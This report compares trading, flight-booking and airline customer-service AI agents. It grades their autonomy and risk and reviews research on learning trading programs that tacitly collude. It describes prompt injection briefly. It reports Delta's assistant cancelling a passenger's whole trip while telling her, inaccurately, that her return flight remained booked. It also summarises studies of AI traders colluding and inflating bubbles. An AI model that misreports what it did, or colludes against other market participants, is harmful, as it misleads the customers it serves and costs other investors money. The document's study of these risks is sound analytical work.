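# Trading agents, flight-booking assistants and customer service agents: how their risks differ and what a safety assessment must cover

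## The three agents and whom each one works for

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions, whereas an ordinary chatbot only returns text. Most commercial agents today connect a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate more) to other software, so that the model's output can place an order or change a record. Companies now offer such agents to the public for trading securities, booking flights and answering customers. These agents often run on the same models, but they differ in whom they act for, how fast they act, how hard their actions are to undo, and who bears the loss when something goes wrong. A safety assessment that suits one of them can therefore miss most of what matters about another.

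### How an agent works

In law and in everyday speech, an agent is somebody who acts for another person with that person's authority. Ruppert, an executive at FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, starts from this meaning in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. He describes AI agents as systems that plan, decide and act towards goals "without predefined rules or logic programming". Taken literally, this goes too far. Agents on the market operate under many rules written in advance, although nobody writes the sequence of steps for a particular request beforehand.

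The model produces that sequence one step at a time, in a loop. A surrounding program sends the model a text containing the agent's instructions, the user's request and a list of tools. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside itself, for example to look up a fare, place an order or issue a refund. The model then outputs either a reply to the user or a tool request with the details filled in, such as "buy, Ford, $200". If it outputs a tool request, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends the whole text back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies to the user or the program reaches its step limit.

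Two well-known faults follow from this design. The first is hallucination, in which a language model presents a false statement as fact. This happens because the model produces likely text, which can be false. In an agent, a hallucination can end up in a tool request as well as in a reply. The second is vulnerability to prompt injection, which is text placed in material the agent reads that makes it follow someone other than the person it works for. Instructions, requests, web pages and tool results all reach the model as text, so anyone who controls part of that text can try to steer the agent. For example, a trading agent that checks social media before placing orders takes in text from strangers all day. An approval step, which makes the agent stop until a person confirms the action, is a partial defence against both faults.

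An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. The operator is the firm that configures the agent and offers it to users, and it may also be the principal. The counterparty is the person, firm or agent on the other side of the transaction or conversation. A policy is the set of written rules the operator gives the agent, such as which tickets it may refund.

### Three products of 2026

The US broker Robinhood opened its platform to outside agents on 27 May 2026. A customer opens a separate account, puts money in it and connects an agent, which can trade only with that money. At launch, agents could trade only shares, but Robinhood said it would add options, futures and cryptocurrency later (Robinhood, 2026). Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* lists tools for reading balances, positions and order history and for placing the various types of order. The agent can also see every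 other account the customer holds at Robinhood, including the account numbers.

At the end of September, Robinhood added agents to its own app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the user names the agent, picks a model and types requests in plain English. These requests range from a single purchase to a standing task, such as checking the market every morning and trading when certain conditions hold. However, Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, marks such standing tasks as "coming soon".

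The investor is the principal in both versions, but the operator differs. When a customer connects an outside assistant, the customer configures it, and Robinhood supplies the account and the tools. With the in-app agent, Robinhood is the operator, so a broker is between the investor and the investor's agent. A broker that earns money on each order has some reason to prefer an agent that trades often. The counterparty is whoever takes the other side of the trade, normally a stranger.

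The flight-booking agent is made by Booked AI, a company in Melbourne. In November 2026 it completed a live booking with Mastercard, Basis Theory, which stores card details, and Travelport, which links travel sellers to airlines' fares and reservations. The Paypers reported that the agent fetched a current offer from a major international airline through Travelport, and that the customer confirmed the flight and fare in the conversation. The agent then started a payment using a substitute for the card number, and a Mastercard check confirmed that the payment matched what the customer had approved. Travelport's and the airline's systems issued the ticket, and the airline remained the merchant. This one booking shows that the systems can work together, but not how often the agent would find the right flight.

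Here the traveller was the principal, Booked AI the operator and the airline the counterparty. These roles are less clear in business travel, for which Booked AI (2026) is developing a product with "policy-aware booking workflows". An employer who pays for the trip also sets limits on it, so the agent has to account for the employer's wishes as well as those of the person making the request.

The service agent is Delta Concierge, an assistant in Delta Air Lines' app that the company opened to all members of its loyalty programme in August 2026. It answers questions, tracks bags and offers rebooking when a flight is disrupted. It can also cancel a trip and then submit a refund request or immediately issue a travel credit. According to Delta's *More control, fewer taps*, it can cancel only a full itinerary, not a single flight within it. Delta is both operator and principal, and the passenger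 is the counterparty, even though Delta presents the assistant as a membership benefit. Like a clerk at the airline's desk, Concierge helps the passenger as far as Delta's rules allow.

Other airlines give their service agents less to do. Southwest's agent answers questions from an approved body of knowledge and sends customers to the airline's website to change a booking, according to *Southwest Airlines gives every traveler always-on service with Agentforce* (2026), published by its supplier, Salesforce. With those tools, an agent can misinform a passenger but cannot cancel a flight by mistake. Southwest's agent escalates a case to a human employee if it still doesn't understand the customer after two requests for clarification, and immediately for safety concerns and legal issues.

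### General models in narrow jobs

These products often run on general-purpose models. Robinhood's customers can choose GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6 Sol from OpenAI, or Opus 4.8 from Anthropic, none of which is specialized for securities. They can also connect outside assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, as well as Claude Code and Codex, which programmers use to write software. A programming assistant becomes a trading agent when its user gives it the address of Robinhood's server and permission to trade. Robinhood's launch in May also included a virtual credit card for agents, and the company gave the cheapest available flight as an example purchase. The same assistant could therefore trade shares and buy airline tickets.

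Ryanair tested five general models on 12,000 real customer questions before choosing Amazon Nova 2 Lite for customer service, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which sells the model. In February 2026 the airline replaced 12 AI agents, each for a separate subject, with a single agent for baggage, refunds, bookings and disruptions.

How narrow an agent is depends mostly on the tools and permissions its operator grants. *Last to board*, in The Business Times, describes a reporter's test of Tara, the assistant of the Indian travel company Ixigo. The reporter asked for a trip to a fintech festival in Mumbai and got flights a week too early, because Ixigo had limited Tara to a few sources and it failed to find the festival's dates. Rajnish Kumar, Ixigo's co-chief executive, conceded the failure but defended the limit. "The more tools you give AI, the more non-deterministic it becomes,"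 he said. Ixigo gave up some usefulness for predictability, which seems reasonable when a mistake could leave a customer with a paid ticket for the wrong date. A safety test of the bare model therefore covers only part of the agent. Delta's assistant mostly answered questions in its first version, but once Delta added a cancellation tool, the same error could also lose a customer their seat.

### Trading algorithms and trading agents

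Automated trading is much older than language models. When Robinhood brought agents to retail customers, Semafor wrote that institutional investors "have long deployed automated systems". Most of the evidence on how automated orders affect markets concerns those older systems.

The simplest of them is a fixed rule that turns a condition into an order. Robinhood's own list of example requests contains one: buy $100 of a given stock every time its price falls 2% or more in a day. Statistical algorithms estimate something from past prices first. A mean-reversion strategy, for instance, assumes that a price which has strayed from its average will tend to return. In a basic version the program takes the average price μ and the standard deviation σ over the last 20 days, say, and computes

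z = (P − μ) / σ

for the current price P. It buys when z drops below −2, meaning that the price lies more than two standard deviations under its average, and sells when z is back at 0. Other algorithms adjust their own behaviour by reinforcement learning: the program tries out orders, records the profit and shifts towards the orders that earned more. Most of these systems take in numbers and put out orders.

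Because a language-model trading agent takes in sentences, it can act on a vague wish, a company report or a rumour, which no fixed rule can do, but it can also misread any of them. A fixed rule always gives the same order for the same input, but a language model may not, because it usually picks its words partly at random. Language-model agents are also slow compared with the fastest trading algorithms, which react in millionths of a second. AWS reports a response time of 2.9 seconds for Ryanair's agent, down from 18.

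In practice the two mix. One of Robinhood's launch examples has an active trader use an agent to test a mean-reversion strategy on past prices and then run it. The language model turns the trader's request into a strategy, but the strategy is decades old. If the model gets a number wrong while setting up a rule, every later order repeats the mistake. When it judges each order separately, its mistakes vary from order to order, and only repeated runs will reveal how often they occur.

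The older evidence therefore applies in part. A market receives orders regardless of what produced them, so findings about many programs selling into the same price fall remain relevant to language-model agents that behave alike. Findings that depend on extreme speed apply less well. Evidence from purely numerical algorithms provides no information about prompt injection or misunderstood instructions, because those algorithms don't take instructions in plain language.

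### One ticket, two agents

It is easiest to see whom an agent works for when two agents handle the same booking. Suppose a traveller has paid $420 for a non-refundable return ticket and wants to fly home a day later than booked. Non-refundable means the airline keeps the fare if she cancels, though it may still let her change flights for a fee. Suppose also that this airline charges $75 plus any difference in fare for a change, and waives both if it has itself moved the flight by more than three hours. The later flight costs $60 more, so the change should cost $135.

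The traveller's booking assistant opens the reservation, searches for seats and reads the conditions, which airlines often write in plain text that software cannot easily interpret. It then asks the airline for the change. The airline's service agent opens the same reservation, checks whether the schedule has changed, applies the policy and reissues the ticket. Both agents may call much the same functions. Gatemand explains in *Sabre, PayPal, Mindtrip, bet on AI to replace travel tabs* that the travel technology company Sabre, for example, supplies shopping, pricing and servicing systems to both airlines and agencies. However, only the airline's side has permission to waive a fee.

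If the airline has moved the flight by 50 minutes and the service agent waives the $135 anyway, the booking assistant has done very well for its principal, but the service agent has given away money that its principal had not agreed to give. If the airline has moved the flight by four hours and the service agent still charges the $135, the booking assistant has failed to object, and the airline has gained money that the traveller was entitled to keep under the airline's own rules. A test that checks only whether the change went through would pass both agents in both cases.

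The airline should decide when to be generous, even though it may often want to be and a happy passenger may well be worth more than $135. If it lets its agent waive up to $150 for goodwill, the waiver falls within policy and nobody has suffered an unauthorised loss. Similarly, a traveller's assistant that pays $135 without asking may have bought a change that she would have declined at that price.

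Encounters roughly like this already happen. Ixigo uses voice bots to phone airlines' customer care lines and chase refunds for travellers. An airline can also refuse to deal with such software. United Airlines announced on 11 November 2026 that outside AI agents may not make, modify or service its tickets without permission, according to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*. A traveller with a United ticket would therefore have to ask for the change herself.

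An agent can also fail both sides at once. In August 2026 a passenger, Colleen McCarthy, asked Delta Concierge to cancel the outbound half of a return trip between New York and Los Angeles. Concierge replied that her flight home remained booked. The refund record she posted lists both flights and returns all 32,400 miles she had spent, and by her account Delta's staff then wanted almost twice as much for a one-way ticket home. View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026) suggests that a return trip can be one ticket with two coupons, so keeping half of it may require a new ticket at a new price, and that the reply may have described her request rather than what Delta's system had done. This is one passenger's account and a blogger's inference about the cause, but it fits Delta's statement that Concierge can cancel only whole itineraries.

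### Who can be harmed

| Agent | Principal | Counterparty | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | The investor: trading losses, exposed account data | Traders on the other side, who often gain from a bad order | Other investors, if many agents move a price together |
| Booking | The traveller or employer: wrong flight, unwanted purchase, exposed login or card details | The airline: disputed payments, bookings that break its rules | Companions on the same booking, other passengers |
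| Service | The company: refunds outside its policy, false promises in its name | The customer: wrong answers, a lost ticket, a refund wrongly refused | People whose records the agent reveals to the wrong person |

Of these, the customer dealing with a service agent is in the most awkward position. An investor chooses a trading agent and can disconnect it, but a passenger who already holds a ticket has to deal with whatever agent the airline provides. She is also the most likely to mistake its answers for advice given in her interest.

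A booking agent could harm other passengers. CNA's *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform* lists automated check-in among United's concerns, because a human has to acknowledge the ban on dangerous items such as explosives. United treats this as a regulatory risk, but if the acknowledgement helps keep those items off planes, software that clicks through it also endangers everyone else on board.

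Only the trading agent has an obvious way to harm a whole market. Roberts raises the possibility that agents confer and move into or out of an asset together, which could make prices more volatile or set off a panic. He offers this as a hypothetical, and Robinhood's rollout is too recent to show whether it will happen. Agents could also move together without conferring, because customers who choose from the same three models and ask similar questions about the same news may get similar answers. Limiting how much each customer can lose does little to limit their combined effect on the price.

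## Conceptual frameworks for comparing agents

Besides knowing whom an agent works for, an assessor has to judge how freely it acts and how much it can affect its environment. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, so that regulators can fit their requirements to the kind of agent.

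### Four scales

Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction or control. Its six levels are based on the car industry's levels of driving automation. At A.0, the system can act only as its principal dictates. At A.1, it performs a single automated task, and at A.2, it performs a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over. An A.3 agent does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. An A.4 agent does everything alone in certain circumstances and is overseen by the principal in all others. At A.5, nobody oversees the agent, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider undesirable unless its reach and abilities are very limited and its aims reliably match people's.

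Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and change it. The grade depends on the agent's causal impact and on the type of environment:

| Environment | No impact (observation only) | Minor impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

A minor impact is local and usually temporary, an intermediate one lasts and affects several systems, and a comprehensive one approaches full control. A simulated environment is a closed space that people can often reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who act on its output. In a physical environment, it handles objects directly, and the results may be impossible to undo.

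Goal complexity runs from GC.0 to GC.5. An agent at GC.0 has no goal. At GC.1 it pursues one goal directly, and at GC.2 it pursues one goal through a longer sequence of actions. At GC.3 it splits a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly. At GC.4 it has to order many subgoals and balance them against each other, and at GC.5 it also generates its own goals and interprets vague ones. Generality runs from no ability in any domain (G.0) through a single task (G.1), a family of related tasks (G.2), several different kinds of task (G.3) and most human cognitive tasks (G.4) to all human cognitive tasks (G.5).

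The four grades together form an "agentic profile". AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, gets A.3, E.1, GC.2 and G.1, and a Waymo driverless car gets A.4, E.4, GC.4 and G.2. ChatGPT-3.5, which could only converse, gets A.2, E.2, GC.3 and G.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets the same grade for generality and one grade higher on each of the other scales. A profile describes a specific deployment, because adding a tool can change the profile even if the model stays the same.

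### Grades for the three agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not grade any of the three agents compared here, so the grades below are this report's own. The trading agent is an outside assistant connected to Robinhood, with a standing instruction to check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions are met. The flight-booking agent is Booked AI's agent in its November booking, and the customer service agent is Delta Concierge when it cancels a trip.

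| | Trading agent | Booking agent | Service agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.4: places orders alone, within the money in its account | A.3: searches and pays, but the traveller confirms the flight and fare | A.4: cancels whole itineraries and issues credit, apparently without an employee's approval |
| Efficacy | E.3: small orders that no person has to carry out | E.3: one ticket, which software issues | E.3: one passenger's trip, changed directly in the airline's records |
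| Goal complexity | GC.3: checks conditions, picks an order, places it | GC.3: search, confirmation, payment and ticket | GC.2: one goal, a short series of steps |
| Generality | G.3: the assistant can also write software or plan a trip | G.2: tasks around one kind of purchase | G.2: tasks around the airline's own trips |

The efficacy grade required a decision, because software that moves real money fits none of the three environments. A stock exchange isn't simulated, and nobody normally resets it after a bad order. It isn't mediated, because computers match the order and no person has to act on it. It isn't physical either, because a share isn't a tangible object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel introduce degrees of efficacy by contrasting a financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars, but their environments don't clearly cover the second.

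Physical environments are riskier largely because no person intervenes between the agent's action and its result, and because the result lasts. Both are true of orders, tickets and cancellations, so the table treats all three agents' environments as physical. A stricter reader could choose the mediated row, which would lower every agent to E.2 and leave them still tied.

The trading agent and the service agent therefore have the same grades for autonomy and efficacy, the two scales that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel connect most closely with oversight and risk. They suggest continuous monitoring and a means of override for any A.4 agent, which is sensible for both but gives an assessor no reason to treat a stock order differently from a cancelled trip. The two agents differ in goal complexity, but this difference does not match their risk. The service agent has the simplest goal, yet Colleen McCarthy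 says that when she made a simple request to cancel one flight, she lost her flight home as well.

### Speed, scale, reversibility, principal and coupling

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest in a footnote that speed, scale and reversibility could improve their efficacy matrix. The list should also include the principal, as well as coupling, which is how much one agent's actions change the situation other agents face.

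| | Trading agent | Booking agent | Service agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | An order can fill within a second | The purchase waits for the traveller | A cancellation can take effect during the conversation |
| Scale | One account, possibly many orders | Usually one trip at a time | One configuration for all customers |
| Reversibility | Only through a new trade at a new price | Free or expensive, depending on the fare and the time since purchase | Often easy for the company and hard for the customer |
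| Principal | The investor | The traveller, sometimes with an employer | The company, not the person in the conversation |
| Coupling | Strong: agents trade at a shared price | Weak: agents compete for seats | Weak, though one faulty setting affects many customers |

Every row except speed clearly separates the trading agent from the service agent, which autonomy failed to do.

Reversibility differs in kind as well as degree. Suppose a trading agent buys 100 shares at $50 when the investor wanted 10. He can sell the extra 90, worth $4,500, but only at the new price. If the share typically moves 2% a day and its daily moves are independent, the typical gain or loss after t days is about

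$4,500 × 0.02 × √t,

which is $90 after one day and $180 after four. The mistake may even make money, so the investor may never look into it. A traveller with a wrong $420 ticket may get everything back until a free cancellation period ends and nothing an hour later. The trading agent needs monitoring that catches errors early at any time, whereas the booking agent needs a check before a known deadline. With the service agent, much depends on who tries to undo the mistake. An airline can usually restore a trip while seats remain, but the passenger can't do it herself.

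*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to interfere, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. An approval step gives people a chance to interfere and would lower the trading agent from A.4 to A.3, but it would not make a completed trade easier to undo.

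### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. For example, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask permission before every action, while a program that can only use a calculator has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised.

The five levels describe the user's role. At level 1 the user is an "operator", who does the planning and gets help from the agent on demand. (Elsewhere in this reference, "operator" means the firm that configures the agent.) At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time. At level 3 the agent leads and consults the user about her preferences. At level 4 the user is an approver, and the agent asks for her input only when it is stuck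 or needs her to approve a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these levels to sort companies' internal agents by risk. However, level numbers aren't equivalent across schemes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the five roles with an older scale by Morris and colleagues, in which level 3 means the human and the AI collaborate as equals.

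Booked AI's customer was an approver when confirming the fare. The investor with a standing instruction is close to an observer, although he can still change the instruction. Delta Concierge is harder to place, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the request. Here the user is the passenger, while the principal is Delta. She may approve every step of a change that Delta sees only in its logs. Her approval protects her from a cancellation she doesn't want, but it doesn't protect Delta from an undeserved waiver, because she will gladly approve one.

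Approval can also fail when the user and the principal are the same person. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping and the difficulty of knowing which actions are consequential among the unsolved problems of level 4. An investor who has approved 40 sensible orders this week probably reads the next one less carefully than a traveller who makes two bookings a year reads each of them.

To measure autonomy, Feng and colleagues propose letting an agent attempt tasks alone and then giving it more help in each round until its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. The amount of help it needs determines its autonomy level. A low level could mean that the developer built in a stop or that the agent isn't good enough to work alone, and a safety assessment has to establish which. They also propose certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may run. A developer would have to renew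 the certificate when the agent's tools change, as happened when Delta added cancellation to its agent.

### Hidden information, hidden action and divided loyalty

Economists have long studied what goes wrong when people delegate, which they call principal-agent problems. The agent usually knows more than the principal and wants different things, and close supervision can be so burdensome that delegating is no longer worthwhile. Kolt applies this theory and the law of agency to AI agents. He uses the law only as a source of ideas, because the leading summary of US agency law treats programs as instruments of the people who use them.

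Hidden information is what a principal cannot find out before delegating, such as whether a general assistant is good at picking shares. Hidden action is what the principal cannot observe after delegating. Both problems are severe in trading because luck obscures skill. Suppose an agent beats the market by an average of 4 percentage points a year, with a yearly standard deviation of 20 points. After T years, the standard error of the measured average is 20/√T points, so the 4-point advantage takes 100 years to reach twice the standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

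A traveller can check the date and price on her ticket, but she doesn't see the cheaper flights that the booking agent left out. An airline can store every conversation with its customer service agent, but its staff can't read them all. Kolt doubts that traditional monitoring can keep up with the speed and scale of AI agents. He also finds it unclear how anyone could penalise a program, and argues for dividing liability among the people and firms that design, operate and use it.

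Loyalty raises a different problem with AI agents than with human ones. Kolt sees only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. However, profit-seeking companies build the most advanced agents, and an agent can favour its maker without having interests of its own. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) cite an example from OpenAI's published rules for its models, in which a model declines to give information about a competitor's product. An airline's service agent that doesn't mention a rival's cheaper flight is loyal to its principal, the airline, but a booking agent that does the same fails the traveller. A tester therefore has to establish who the principal is before counting the omission as a fault.

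Riedl and Desai want an agent to serve its principal except where that would break the law. Kolt wants it to respect wider social interests too, because its actions affect third parties. The disagreement hardly matters for an ordinary flight booking, but it matters a great deal if many trading agents sell into a falling market. Each sale may be lawful and sensible for the investor, yet together the sales deepen the fall for everyone.

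### Attitudes to risk

A loyal agent can still choose badly for its principal by taking risks that she wouldn't take. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, start from expected utility, the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty:

EU(A) = Σ p(Sᵢ) × u(A | Sᵢ)

Here p(Sᵢ) is the probability that the world is in state Sᵢ, and u(A | Sᵢ) is the value of action A's outcome in that state. An agent that follows this rule is indifferent between a safe option and a gamble with the same average value. Most people are not indifferent, and Clatterbuck and colleagues cite lottery experiments by Holt and Laury in which 56–81% of participants were risk-averse and only 13–29% were risk-neutral.

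In their investment case, a financial adviser stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on an extremely risky bet and wins. The client ends up slightly richer than a safer investment would have made him. He has lost nothing if his caution is only a strategy for getting money, but if he also minds people gambling with his savings, the adviser has deprived him of something he valued. An assessor who looks only at returns would miss this, so a test of a trading agent should also measure the risk of its orders before the outcomes are known.

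A tight flight connection raises the same issue. Suppose one itinerary costs $300 and has a 10% chance of a missed connection, another costs $360 and has a 1% chance, and missing the connection costs the traveller $500. The expected costs are $350 and $365. A risk-neutral agent books the tight connection, but a cautious traveller might pay $15 more on average for the safer one. If she is flying to a wedding and puts the cost of a missed connection at $1,200, the expected costs become $420 and $372, and the risk-neutral agent also picks the safer itinerary. Her past bookings may not reveal whether she is cautious or would have lost a lot by missing those connections. If the agent asks her to confirm only the price and the times, its own attitude to risk has already shaped the choice.

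Clatterbuck and colleagues find copying a principal's attitude to risk most plausible for representatives, which stand in for a person as a lawyer or personal assistant does. Tools only have to produce good outcomes, so experts can set their risk attitude or offer users a menu of options. The researchers don't count travel agents as representatives. One of their examples is a broker's menu of model portfolios. Over 1970–2014, $10,000 would have grown to $389,519 in the conservative portfolio and $892,028 in the aggressive one, with maximum losses of 14% and 44.4%. An agent that copied a nervous investor's attitude to risk could therefore cost him a lot of money in the long run.

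Such a menu seems suitable for trading agents, while a booking agent could show the chance of a missed connection and let the traveller decide. A customer service agent needs to do more than match its principal's attitude to risk. An airline that handles thousands of cancellations can accept a small risk in each because the results average out, but the passenger has only one trip. If the agent is 97% sure that a cancellation will leave her return flight intact, the airline may be content to go ahead, whereas she would want the agent to stop and check. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the philosopher Lara Buchak's view that anyone deciding for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. That rule favours checking when applied to the passenger, who bears the loss even though she isn't the principal.

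### What concepts cannot supply

Conceptual analysis helps an assessor decide what to measure, but it cannot supply failure rates. The expected yearly loss from one type of mistake is roughly N × p × c, where N is the number of tasks per year, p the probability of the mistake and c its average cost. Scale affects N and reversibility affects c, but p has to come from tests or experience. Two customer service agents can be equally autonomous by any definition and still have different values of p. If each handles a million conversations a year and each mistake costs $200, the expected loss is $200,000 for an agent with a p of 0.1% and $2 million for one with a p of 1%.

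The academic literature on governing agents offers little help in comparing them. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, reviewed 21 peer-reviewed works and labelled only one empirical, a study of practitioners' views. They excluded 33 others for lack of peer review, so their sample may understate how much empirical research exists.

Even with a reliable p, the formula would miss part of the risk from trading agents, because it adds up separate losses and ignores the agents' combined effect on the price.

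## Market models and simulations of trading agents

Trading agents affect one another through the market price, so they can do harm together even if each one behaves sensibly. Booking and customer service agents largely don't pose this risk. Most of the evidence on these combined effects comes from mathematical models and from simulations in which programs trade with each other in an artificial market.

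### How small correlations add up

Suppose N agents each place one order in the same minute, and count purchases as positive and sales as negative. Each order has variance σ², and any two orders have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the total order flow is then

Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For independent agents, ρ is 0 and the variance is Nσ². With N = 10,000 and ρ = 0.01, the bracket equals 100.99, so the variance is about 101 times as large as for independent agents. The typical imbalance between buying and selling is the square root of the variance, so it is about 10 times as large. If the standard deviation of a single order is $200, the typical imbalance is $20,000 for independent agents and about $201,000 for the slightly correlated ones.

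A tester comparing two agents' orders would need about 40,000 pairs of orders to distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero. Among 10 agents, that correlation raises the variance of their combined orders by only 9%, and it takes 101 agents to double it. A pilot with a few dozen customers would therefore probably miss the correlation.

The formula assumes that all agents trade similar amounts, that every pair is equally correlated and that nobody reacts to the price during the minute. The last two assumptions are most likely to fail in a crisis. Correlation may be close to zero on a quiet day and jump when the same alarming news reaches every agent. Falling prices can also prompt more sales. If each fall of 1% triggers enough selling to lower the price by another 0.5%, an initial fall of 1% grows to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2%. During the Flash Crash of 2010, automated selling lowered prices,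 which triggered more automated selling.

Correlated orders aren't always harmful. If a company admits to fraud, its shareholders have good reason to sell at once, and the price should fall. Correlated orders are dangerous when they come from shared errors. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a market can produce sensible prices even if individual traders are naive, but that this argument assumes their errors are independent. Agents running the same underlying model may make the same errors. The correlation of 0.01 used above is an illustration, not an estimate for real agents.

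### How pricing algorithms learn to collude

Agents can also do harm together by learning to keep prices high without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would do this in a standard model where a few firms repeatedly set prices. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. A price cut set off a period of punishment, after which the programs gradually returned to high prices. The result held when the researchers varied costs, demand, the number of firms and the amount of uncertainty.

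The programs used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimated long-run value, Q, for each action x in each state s. After every round it updates one entry:

new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [profit + δ × best Q(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, δ is the weight on future profits, and α is the weight on new experience. Suppose the old value is 50, the profit is 8, the best value in the next state is 55, α is 0.1 and δ is 0.9. The new value is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (8 + 0.9 × 55) = 50.75. The program usually chooses the action with the highest value but sometimes tries a random one. Random actions become rarer as training continues.

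This rule doesn't refer to rivals, but if the state includes last round's prices, the table can come to favour a high price after high prices and a low price after a price cut. Together, these responses amount to cooperation backed by punishment.

### Speculators that hold back

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) moved the experiment to a securities market. In each round a new asset is traded, and a few speculators know exactly what it is worth. Noise traders buy or sell at random. Information-insensitive investors ignore news and buy more when the price is lower. A market maker, which stands ready to trade with everyone, sees the speculators' and noise traders' orders only as a total. It sets the price to limit both its pricing errors and the cost of holding assets.

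Collusion here means placing smaller orders. Suppose two speculators know that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1. If they compete, each buys about 3,330 shares and earns about $11,100. If they collude, each buys 2,500 and earns $12,500. The price rises by $5 instead of $6.67, so other investors learn less from it about what the share is worth.

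Each speculator is tempted to cheat. If one buys 3,750 shares while the other sticks to 2,500, the cheat earns about $14,100 and the other about $9,400. But if the other speculator responds by competing in every later round, the cheat has gained about $1,600 once and loses about $1,400 a round from then on. Holding back pays for anyone who values next round's profit at more than about 53% of this round's. (The market maker in the full model also adapts its pricing to the speculators' behaviour, which this example leaves out.)

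Speculators can't see each other's orders, so they have to detect cheating from the price, which noise traders also move. Dou and colleagues show mathematically that rational speculators can't sustain collusion through punishment if there is too much noise or too few information-insensitive investors. They then replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs, whose state consisted of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. The programs earned more than competitive profits even where the theory rules out collusion through punishment, because two different mechanisms could raise profits.

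Dou and colleagues attribute the first to "artificial intelligence". Early in training, the programs often trade at random, and large orders earn good profits against random opponents. They all therefore switch to large orders, which makes the price follow the asset's value closely and brings profits down to the competitive level. Through occasional experiments, the programs then learn that small orders earn more in rounds after a moderate price move. Once they all trade this way, moderate moves become the norm and the pattern sustains itself. After a big move they all go back to large orders, which works as a punishment although nobody programmed one.

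The second mechanism, "artificial stupidity", is a learning error. When noise traders happen to buy heavily at the same time as a program, they push up the price it pays, and a large order loses a lot of money. The program then lowers its estimate of the value of large orders so sharply that it stops placing them, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. A lucky gain has no such lasting effect, because the program repeats the order until later results bring the estimate back down. The programs therefore gradually stop placing large orders, and each one benefits because the others avoid them too.

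| | Punishment ("artificial intelligence") | Learning error ("artificial stupidity") |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arises | Little noise and many information-insensitive investors | Much noise, or few information-insensitive investors |
| Effect of more noise | Weaker collusion | Stronger collusion |
| Effect of more speculators | Weaker collusion | Weaker collusion |
| Who mainly pays | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |

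Under both mechanisms, more collusion makes prices less accurate and reduces liquidity, so it is harder to trade without moving the price. An investor using a Robinhood agent is more likely to lose money from such collusion than to profit from it. The agent lacks information about what a share is really worth, and if it buys on a rumour, it resembles a noise trader.

Market makers can learn a similar restraint. They earn the spread, the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes an experiment by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers trained by reinforcement learning settled on spreads above the competitive level. Goldstein (2026) presented follow-up work with Dou and Ji in which programs that plan ahead learned to push a price up together and then unwind their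 positions, producing a bubble and a crash. This is more worrying than undersized orders because it makes prices more volatile as well as less accurate.

### Objections to the collusion results

Some of the criticism concerns the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. Dou and colleagues accept that the learning error may not count as collusion in the sense that Calvano and colleagues use, but argue that it has largely the same effects on profits and prices. The label matters for deciding whether anyone has broken the law, but an assessor doesn't need it to find out whether other investors lose money.

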